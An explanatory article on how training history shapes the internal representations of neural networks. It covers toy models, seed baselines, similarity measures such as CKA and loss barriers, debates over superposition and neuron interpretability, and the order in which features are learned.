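# How the path of training shapes the representations a neural network learns

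## Why two equally good networks can differ inside

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these numbers until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The people who run the training choose the examples, the network's design and the measure of success, but not the internal computation that results, and two networks with the same score can reach their answers by different means. One possible reason is that their training histories differ. Engineers may show one network its examples in another order, start it from the weights of an older model, or add layers to it halfway through training. Working out how such choices affect a network's internal computation is a task for interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks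 compute and how.

### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are its adjustable numbers. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* repeatedly finds which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves every weight a small step in that direction. The weights usually start at random values, and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. Both are determined by the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so if two runs differ only in their seed, any differences between the resulting networks are due to chance. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training.

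A network computes in *layers*, each of which uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute new ones. The numbers at a layer are its *activations*, and their pattern for a given input is the network's *representation* of that input. A single unit in a layer is a *neuron*. Modern language models are transformers, whose layers contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that work on each position separately.

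A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the text being in French. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point and look for features as directions in that space. The further the point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This is an approximation. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four strengths, which should not happen if each direction has one fixed meaning. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

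Researchers in this field often use two tools. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that they train on a network's activations to test whether certain information can be read from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then examine these directions as candidate features.

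### One answer from two cues

The *endpoint* of training means its final conditions (architecture, data distribution and objective) and the performance reached under them. Networks with the same endpoint can differ inside in several ways, some of them trivial. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but changes nothing else. Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps. For example, one can compute *x*² − *y*² by squaring and subtracting, and another by multiplying (*x* − *y*) by (*x* + *y*), so their intermediate quantities differ. The most important possibility in practice is that the networks agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs.

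A simple example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In the training data the two inputs are always equal, and the correct output is their shared value. (Similarly, in a set of photographs where every cow stands on grass, shape and background both identify the animal.) The squared error is proportional to (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. The pair (1, 0) uses only the first input, (0, 1) uses only the second, and (½, ½) averages them. On a new example where the inputs differ, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the three networks output 1, 0 and ½.

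Gradient descent can reach different solutions even when the final data and the final loss are the same. Because the inputs are always equal, the gradient is the same for both weights, so each step moves both by the same amount and the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (½, ½). Now suppose a run starts at the same point, but the second cue is missing at first, so that *x*₂ = 0. Only *w*₁ changes, and it rises to 1. When the second cue returns, the loss is already zero, so the gradient is zero too and the network stays at (1, 0) however long training continues.

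A small penalty on the squares of the weights would undo this. Among the pairs that add up to 1, (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty would slowly move both weights close to ½.

### Path dependence

*Path dependence* is the extent to which the final network depends on how training proceeded, when final performance is held fixed. The two-cue network is completely path dependent without the penalty, but this dependence disappears with the penalty and enough training time. Real networks have up to trillions of weights, and how closely they resemble either case has to be tested empirically.

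If path dependence is high, circuits that form early survive into the finished network and continue to do the same part of the task. Once an early feature does a job, it removes the error signal that would have trained a competing feature, as the first cue did above. Inspecting the network halfway through training then reveals a good deal about the final model, and a small early intervention can have a large effect. Predicting the outcome requires following the order of events, because no static rule, such as "training finds the simplest circuit that fits", is enough. Two laboratories with slightly different recipes may also end up with models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

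If path dependence is low, later circuits replace earlier ones, as may happen in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Inspecting the network halfway through training is then no longer useful, and the effects of early interventions disappear. But a static rule might work, and different laboratories' models should be similar.

These properties need not occur together, and the answer may well differ between training procedures. It also depends on the level of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across separately trained models. There is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the representations themselves converge on one form, because it relies on similarity scores that recent work has found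 fragile. The survey also notes that an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change. The path of training could therefore affect which components a network uses while hardly affecting the algorithm they carry out.

### Chance and schedule

Sensitivity to random noise is easy to confuse with the lasting effect of a chosen schedule. The two-cue network that starts at (0, 0) has no randomness, but the schedule still determines which cue it uses.

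Suppose instead that each starting weight is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero. When both cues are present throughout, the final *w*₁ scatters around ½ with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Withholding the second cue at first moves the average to 1, a shift that is easy to see against that scatter. With a starting standard deviation of 1, the scatter grows to about 0.7, which is more than the shift of ½ that the schedule produces. The schedule still has the same average effect, but detecting it would take many runs, and comparing one run with another would be nearly useless.

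The *seed baseline* is the difference between runs that share a schedule and differ only in seed. Any claimed effect of training history has to stand out from this baseline, whether researchers compare test scores, compare activations with a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), or measure the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights.

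Chance can also have lasting effects on a network. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, describes an example from her own work. Her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. To see whether some runs were just slower and would catch up, the group looked at checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, which suggests that they were stuck. Some others moved to the cluster that generalised better.

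### Does an explanation need the history?

Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it got there. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of image classifiers, which often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. If researchers intervene during training to stop these neurons from forming, the network performs better, even though the neurons look essential.

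Saphra thinks that switching off a neuron in the finished network to see what breaks can also mislead. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that removing it causes unrelated damage. Removing it may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and a network can behave erratically on those whether or not the neuron is part of its main strategy. Finally, removing a part after training is a different experiment from preventing it from developing, because a trained network may depend on a part even if it would have performed better had that part never developed.

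Others hold that a trained network can be explained without knowing how it was trained. Olah, in an informal note on mechanistic interpretability, compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program file and the architecture as the machine that runs it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a given model is therefore a well-defined question. This view has considerable merit. The weights fix the output for every possible input, so the training history cannot add anything to *what* the finished network computes, and someone who sees the weights (1, 0) can tell that the network reads the first cue.

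They do not know why it was the first and not the second, or whether another run would have gone the same way. Saphra draws a similar distinction between most interpretability research, which studies how a model works, and her own, which studies why it works that way. She grants that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, need no evidence from training history, and that causal claims require interventions as well as observation of training. Researchers still dispute whether someone with only the final weights can reliably tell the parts a network uses from parts left over from earlier in training. The cat neurons suggest that people sometimes get this wrong. Saphra proposes running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work where they exist.

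### What counts as interpretable

"Interpretable" can mean several things. A network may have features that a person can read one at a time. It may have *separable circuits*, so that removing the circuit for one task leaves the others working; otherwise, the circuits are *entangled*. Or it may have a short, faithful description, which correctly predicts what the network does even when someone changes its parts.

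A network can be easy to understand in one respect and hard to understand in another. The AI company Anthropic designed SoLU, a change to the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, to make neurons easier to read. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 per cent, with no loss of performance. But the change may have hidden other features more deeply. If so, individual neurons became easier to read while the network became harder to describe in full. Readable neurons also don't guarantee a complete account. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image classifier AlexNet scored worse on both measures than principal components, the directions along which activations vary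 most. Even when features are legible, the circuits built on them can serve so many tasks that no circuit can be removed on its own.

### Mixed neurons and superposition

A network would be easiest to read if each neuron stood for one thing, but many seem not to. The standard example of such a *polysemantic* neuron is a unit in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) also used this example when explaining why it had turned away from neurons as the unit of analysis.

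The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −½, and setting negative readings to zero removes the error. If two features are active together, each reads ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active at the same time, and it makes individual neurons respond to more than one feature.

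However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features might be perpendicular to each other but not line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

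In late 2026 a dispute broke out over how mixed individual neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition in Inception, which Cammarata had helped to find. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

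According to the essay, most of the remaining mixtures come from the history of training. As a neuron develops, it begins to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary in the final checkpoint but would be unremarkable to someone who had watched it develop, which is very close to Saphra's point.

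In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's answer, whereas earlier work had mostly focused on what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires in two unrelated settings but has the same effect in both. It adds the word "John" when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to say who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

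The replies mostly question the breadth of the evidence. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Its main result is that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the neurons would look as tidy on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that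 the model must pick up on the spot. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suspects that both camps are partly right, with superposition in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) but none in the MLP neurons.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token even if nearly every neuron has only one function. Its parts would then be interpretable, but the model as a whole still could not be described briefly. The neuron count from inneratom-ai therefore does not refute Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, though it weakens the broader claim that networks are "clean". A labelling study from inneratom-ai, announced but not yet published, is meant to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

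## How to test whether training history left a mark

Two training runs end with different weights unless they are exact copies. To attribute a difference to training history, researchers have to keep everything else the same, choose a way to measure the difference, and find out how much runs differ when only the random seed changes. They may be tempted to skip this seed baseline because the extra runs can take as much compute as the experiment itself.

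### Forked runs and common relaxation

In a *forked run*, one training run splits into two partway through. The researcher trains a network for, for example, 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume exactly: the weights, the learning rate, the place in the data and the optimiser's record of recent gradients. Two copies continue from this checkpoint, one as planned and the other with a single change, such as a temporary penalty on large weights. At the end the researcher compares them. The copies share their starting weights and first 10,000 steps, so neither can explain a difference. Repeating the fork at other steps shows when the change matters most.

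A third copy serves as the seed baseline. It continues training as planned, except that it sees the later examples in a new random order. Tiny differences can grow during training, so this copy will also drift away from the original. The change has had its own effect only if the altered copy ends up further from the original than the reshuffled copy does, or if it shifts in a consistent direction across repeated forks.

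Forking alone is not a sufficient test if the copies finish on different data. Suppose one copy trains on English and then French, and the other on French and then English. Networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, so the copy that finished with French will be better at French. This difference reflects what each copy saw last, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects.

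*Common relaxation* gives both networks the same final training. One network trains on A, then B, then C, and the other on B, then A, then C. During C, both get the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of steps, while the researcher keeps measuring the difference between the networks. If the difference falls to the seed baseline, training on C has erased the effect of the earlier order. If it levels off above the baseline, the effect lasts at least as long as the experiment.

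The settings of the final training phase can determine the test's result in advance. With a learning rate near zero, the weights hardly move, so any effect of earlier training remains. A penalty on large weights tends to erase such effects, as in the two-cue network.

### Comparing activations with CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in 2019, and it has become a standard score for comparing representations. The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations *X* at a layer of one and *Y* at a layer of the other. Linear CKA is then

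CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖Cov(*X*, *Y*)‖² / ( ‖Cov(*X*)‖ · ‖Cov(*Y*)‖ )

Here Cov(*X*, *Y*) is the table of covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, Cov(*X*) is the table of covariances among the units within one layer, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer has any linear relation to a unit in the other.

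CKA can fall below 1 even when two networks carry the same features. Suppose a layer has two units, each carrying one feature, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. A second network carries the same features, but one has half the standard deviation. The covariances between the networks are 1 and ½, and the numerator is the sum of their squares, 1.25. The denominator multiplies the root sum of squares of each network's variances. The variances are 1 and 1 in the first network, which gives √2, and 1 and ¼ in the second, which gives about 1.03. CKA is therefore 1.25 / (1.41 × 1.03), or about 0.86. A linear probe can still read both features perfectly from either network, because doubling one of its weights corrects for the difference in scale.

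CKA can also be high when one network lacks a feature that the other has. If the weaker feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one network and is absent from the other, CKA is 0.99995. The score depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the network relies on them.

Because CKA ignores rotation, it also doesn't measure what individual neurons represent. Rotating the two-unit layer by 45 degrees makes each unit carry a mixture of both features. The network is then much harder to understand neuron by neuron, but CKA between the original and rotated layers is still exactly 1.

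### The loss barrier

The loss barrier compares weights instead of activations. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the weights of two networks with the same architecture, and let *L* be the loss. The researcher mixes the weights in proportions 1 − *α* and *α*, computes the loss of each mixture, and finds the largest excess over what a straight line between the two losses would predict:

barrier = max over 0 ≤ *α* ≤ 1 of [ *L*((1 − *α*)*θ*₁ + *αθ*₂) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*₁) − *αL*(*θ*₂) ]

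A barrier near zero means that the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, with no ridge on the straight line between them.

Two networks that compute exactly the same thing can have a large loss barrier between them. For example, suppose one network's hidden units copy *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its output is the first unit minus the second. A second network has the same hidden units in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both output weights zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input. Researchers can reduce this problem by reordering one network's units to match the other's before they mix the weights. Even then, a barrier on the straight path between the networks doesn't rule out a curved path with low loss.

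Two networks can also have a barrier of zero between them and still use different strategies. In the two-cue network, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) use different cues, but the weights at every point on the line between them add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line. The two solutions produce different outputs only when the cues disagree, which never happens in the training data. CKA can miss the difference for the same reason, because it compares only the activations that the chosen inputs produce. To find out whether two histories led to different strategies, researchers need test inputs on which those strategies produce different outputs.

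### Mutlu's experiment with reversed task orders

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) applied common relaxation to small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Phase A contained the digits 0 to 4 and phase B the digits 5 to 9, with ten passes through the data in each. Phase C contained all ten digits in equal numbers. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in a pair started from identical weights, which differed from pair to pair, and one followed the order A-B-C while the other followed B-A-C. The *history score* is 1 minus the average CKA of the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. A score of 0 would mean no difference as measured by CKA.

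Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 updates of phase C. When they met it, their average history score was 0.139, and the two networks gave different answers for about 3.1 per cent of the images. After the full 10,000 updates, the average history score over all 20 pairs was 0.153. The A-B-C networks then got 1.4 per cent of images wrong and the B-A-C networks 1.5 per cent, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent. The most they could have disagreed on is 2.9 per cent, the sum of the two error rates, so if all the figures cover the same images, the networks in a pair seldom got the same digit wrong.

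More training did not shrink the gap. Mutlu extended phase C to 50,000 updates for five pairs, and their score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to establish that the gap grows with training, and Mutlu does not claim that it does.

To test whether training in one order had lost information, Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 updates and trained new linear probes to classify the digit from the fully connected layer. With 500 labelled examples per digit, probe accuracy differed between the two orders by no more than 0.1 percentage points on average. With only 50, probes on the A-B-C networks were 0.6 points more accurate. The representations therefore held nearly the same information about the digits, but it was slightly easier to extract after A-B-C training.

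Two further controls used five pairs each. One tested whether the main experiment's result arose only because A and B had different labels. Mutlu made A upright digits and B the same digits rotated by 90 degrees, so both included all ten labels. All five pairs matched in behaviour, and their average history score was 0.162.

The other control compared the networks' original activation function, ReLU, with LeakyReLU. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, and its slope there is also zero, so a unit whose input is negative for every image stops learning. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope on the negative side. With the same learning rate for both, the scores were equal after 10,000 updates, but after 50,000 they were 0.155 for ReLU and 0.115 for LeakyReLU. ReLU scored higher in all five pairs. This is suggestive, but with only five pairs, the smallest possible *p*-value in the rank test Mutlu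 used is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the difference holds up, part of the effect of training history persists because some units can no longer change.

The experiment is carefully paired, but it lacks a seed baseline. Mutlu reports that the confidence interval for the history score lies well above zero, which is a weak test because any two networks whose CKA similarity is below 1 have a positive score. A better test would also compare two networks that start from the same weights and both follow A-B-C, with only the batches reshuffled. If those two networks also scored 0.14, the order of the tasks would have added nothing. Comparing the existing A-B-C networks across seeds could give a rougher baseline.

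The two-feature example also produced a score of 0.14, and there the only difference was that one network represented one of its features more weakly. Mutlu used no other similarity measure as a main result, so we can't tell from the size of the score whether the two orders led to different features or to the same features at different strengths. The probe results are at least compatible with the second explanation.

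The small probe difference is better evidence that order matters than the history score is. When Mutlu averaged over five probe seeds with 50 examples per digit, the A-B-C network did better in 15 of the 20 pairs, whereas chance should favour each order about equally often. The effect is about half a percentage point, in tiny networks on an easy task. The networks also trained without a penalty on large weights, and such a penalty might have erased the difference.

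### How much language models vary by chance

Language models trained with different seeds usually reach similar performance, and linear probes can read similar information from them. They differ much more in their individual answers and in which neurons and attention heads carry out the computation.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated runs. It extends Pythia, a family of open language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training texts. Results from probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, changed in nearly the same way during training in every run. But the runs agreed only moderately on multiple-choice answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,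 peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If four answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same one about 62 per cent of the time.

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models at first default to the same wrong answers, so it probably doesn't indicate shared understanding. They also found that two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, which had sudden jumps in loss and ended with worse scores. A baseline built from two or three seeds could easily include such a run, or fail to show that such runs can occur.

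Individual neurons match much less well. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. The correlations exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model and about 4 per cent of neurons in the small model. These *universal* neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as firing after a comma or in medical texts.

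*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found that the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the cut-off. After 300,000 steps, the share was 11.3 per cent with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 per cent with 0.5 and 2.4 per cent with 0.6. With the 0.5 cut-off, it had risen from 4.7 per cent after 100,000 steps. Over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Silencing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than silencing all the others, which are about sixteen times as numerous, but this result is surprising enough to need replication.

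Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one clear function, many of those neurons could have no counterpart in another run. Researchers who count the neurons that two training histories have in common should therefore expect a low number, whatever the histories were.

Attention heads seem to recur more reliably across training runs, but unevenly. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run, comparing how the heads distributed attention over the same prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. These scores have no obvious zero point because attention weights are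 never negative, so even unrelated heads will have some similarity. The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did.

Bali and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, made heads considerably more alike across seeds. The penalty in the two-cue network had the same effect. A seed baseline measured under one training recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

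There is less evidence about circuits, which are a level above individual heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Individual heads began and later stopped performing particular roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and models of very different sizes used similar algorithms. Because the study compared checkpoints and model sizes, it doesn't establish that models trained from different seeds would learn the same algorithm. The four tasks were also simple and allow few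 alternative algorithms.

### When the measuring tool has a seed of its own

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so the features they find can differ even when the network is the same. This complicates using them to compare networks with different training histories, since a feature found in only one network may reflect the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model, with the same data in the same order. Only 42 per cent of the features in one had a close match in the other, and only 30 per cent did for a larger autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Many features without a match were still easy to interpret, so being interpretable does not guarantee that a feature will appear again.

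Someone who used sparse autoencoders to compare two training histories could find that most features differ even when the networks are identical. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes.

The lost features matter less than you might expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, though they used a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations, and this held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely those fire. Unstable features tended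 to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different autoencoder runs lie in much the same region of activation space, but each autoencoder divides that region differently. When comparing training histories, it is therefore safer to use features that reappear across autoencoder seeds, or to compare whole regions instead of single directions.

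### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which similarity scores do not measure. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another, froze both parts, and trained only a simple linear layer between them. The *stitching penalty* is the increase in error compared with the intact network that supplied the upper layers.

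For image classifiers that differed only in seed, stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, while CKA between such networks varied widely and could be close to 0. Stitching also worked between networks trained with labels and networks that had first learned from unlabelled images. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. Accuracy fell sharply, so the connecting layer was not learning the task by itself.

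They argue that stitching disagrees with CKA because CKA counts everything in a representation, including what the network never uses. If a researcher added 1,000 units that output random noise to a layer, CKA would fall, but a stitching layer could ignore them. Stitching is therefore a better test of whether useful information survives a change in training history, but a poor test of whether two networks rely on the same cues. For example, the two-cue solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would stitch together perfectly on their training data.

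Bansal and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that some runs with the same early training but different data orders afterward can be connected by a straight line in weight space along which the loss stays low. Compatibility between layers seems to be much more common than this kind of closeness in weights.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is right, training history would be almost irrelevant in the long run. As evidence, they reported that more capable language models were more similar to vision models in how they represent data.

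Some of that rise came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA increases with the ratio of dimensions *d* to inputs *n*, even for unrelated activations. When *d* is eight times *n*, random activations have a CKA of about 0.9. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

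Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which input goes with which activation in one model and recomputing the whole comparison to see what scores arise by chance. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a different measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

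This flaw barely affects Mutlu's result, because with 2,000 images and layers of 64 and 128 units, the chance score is only a few hundredths. But a study of training history still needs a seed baseline, which is the score for two networks trained with the same recipe, because shuffling only gives the score for two unrelated networks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a single tree using the shortest possible links, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also generally rose with model ability, but it weakened when the links had to match in length too. It is debatable whether the tree captures global structure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at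 least half of the total.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbourhood result means much. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, so models can agree just by sorting inputs into the same broad categories. With a collection of 15 million, the share of common neighbours between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection.

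Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. The evidence of fine-grained convergence is therefore better for these pairs, which are also much closer to the case of two runs with different histories. But two networks that agree about which inputs are similar may still use different neurons, heads or cues to work that out.

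## The order in which features are learned

Networks usually learn some features well before others, even when every example is available from the start. This also happens in networks simple enough to solve by hand, where one can calculate whether the order has any lasting effect.

### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a linear network with one hidden layer. Its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of the two layers. Two linear layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but they learn differently because each layer's gradient depends on the other's weights.

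If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into separate *modes*. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how closely the two go together in the data. In a data set about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

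For a single mode, let *a* be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and *b* the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has fully learned the mode when *ab* = *s*. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)  and  d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

If *a* and *b* start out equal, they stay equal, and their product *u* = *ab* obeys

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

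Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, and slow again at the end because little error remains. The result is an S-shaped curve. If *a*₀ is the starting size of the product, then

*u*(*t*) = *s* / [1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*)]

and *u* reaches half its final size at about *t* = ln(*s*/*a*₀)/(2*s*). With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 gets there after about 1.04 time units and a mode of strength 1 after about 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is at less than 1 per cent of its final size.

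### Why learning pauses between features

The squared error in this example, summed over the two modes, starts at 17. It falls to 0.97 by time 1.5, but only to 0.83 by time 2.3. The weak mode grows quickly only after that, and the error is about 0.01 by time 4.5. The loss curve therefore has two steep drops with a plateau between them.

On the plateau the network is close to a *saddle*, a point where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. The strong mode has no error left. For the weak mode, *a* and *b* are both close to zero, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly. Training also starts near a saddle, with all weights close to zero, so researchers call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Larger starting weights make the stages less distinct. With *a*₀ = 0.1, the weak mode has already reached 22 per cent of its final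 size when the strong one is half learned.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the explanation to other network architectures. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a while, and the narrow network's best solution is usually a saddle for the wide one. Training leaves the saddle when another unit starts to behave differently. Learning in this order is one form of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones. A simple solution here is one that needs few units, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads.

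In linear networks, the strength of each mode in the data determines when it is learned. In a simplified attention layer, differences between the heads' starting weights also matter, because a head grows faster as it gets larger. If growth is proportional to the square of a head's size, a head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 when a head that started at 0.009 is still at 0.08. The random seed can therefore determine which head learns the first feature. As this account predicts, giving all modes equal strength removed all but the first plateau in linear networks but only shortened the later plateaus in the attention layer.

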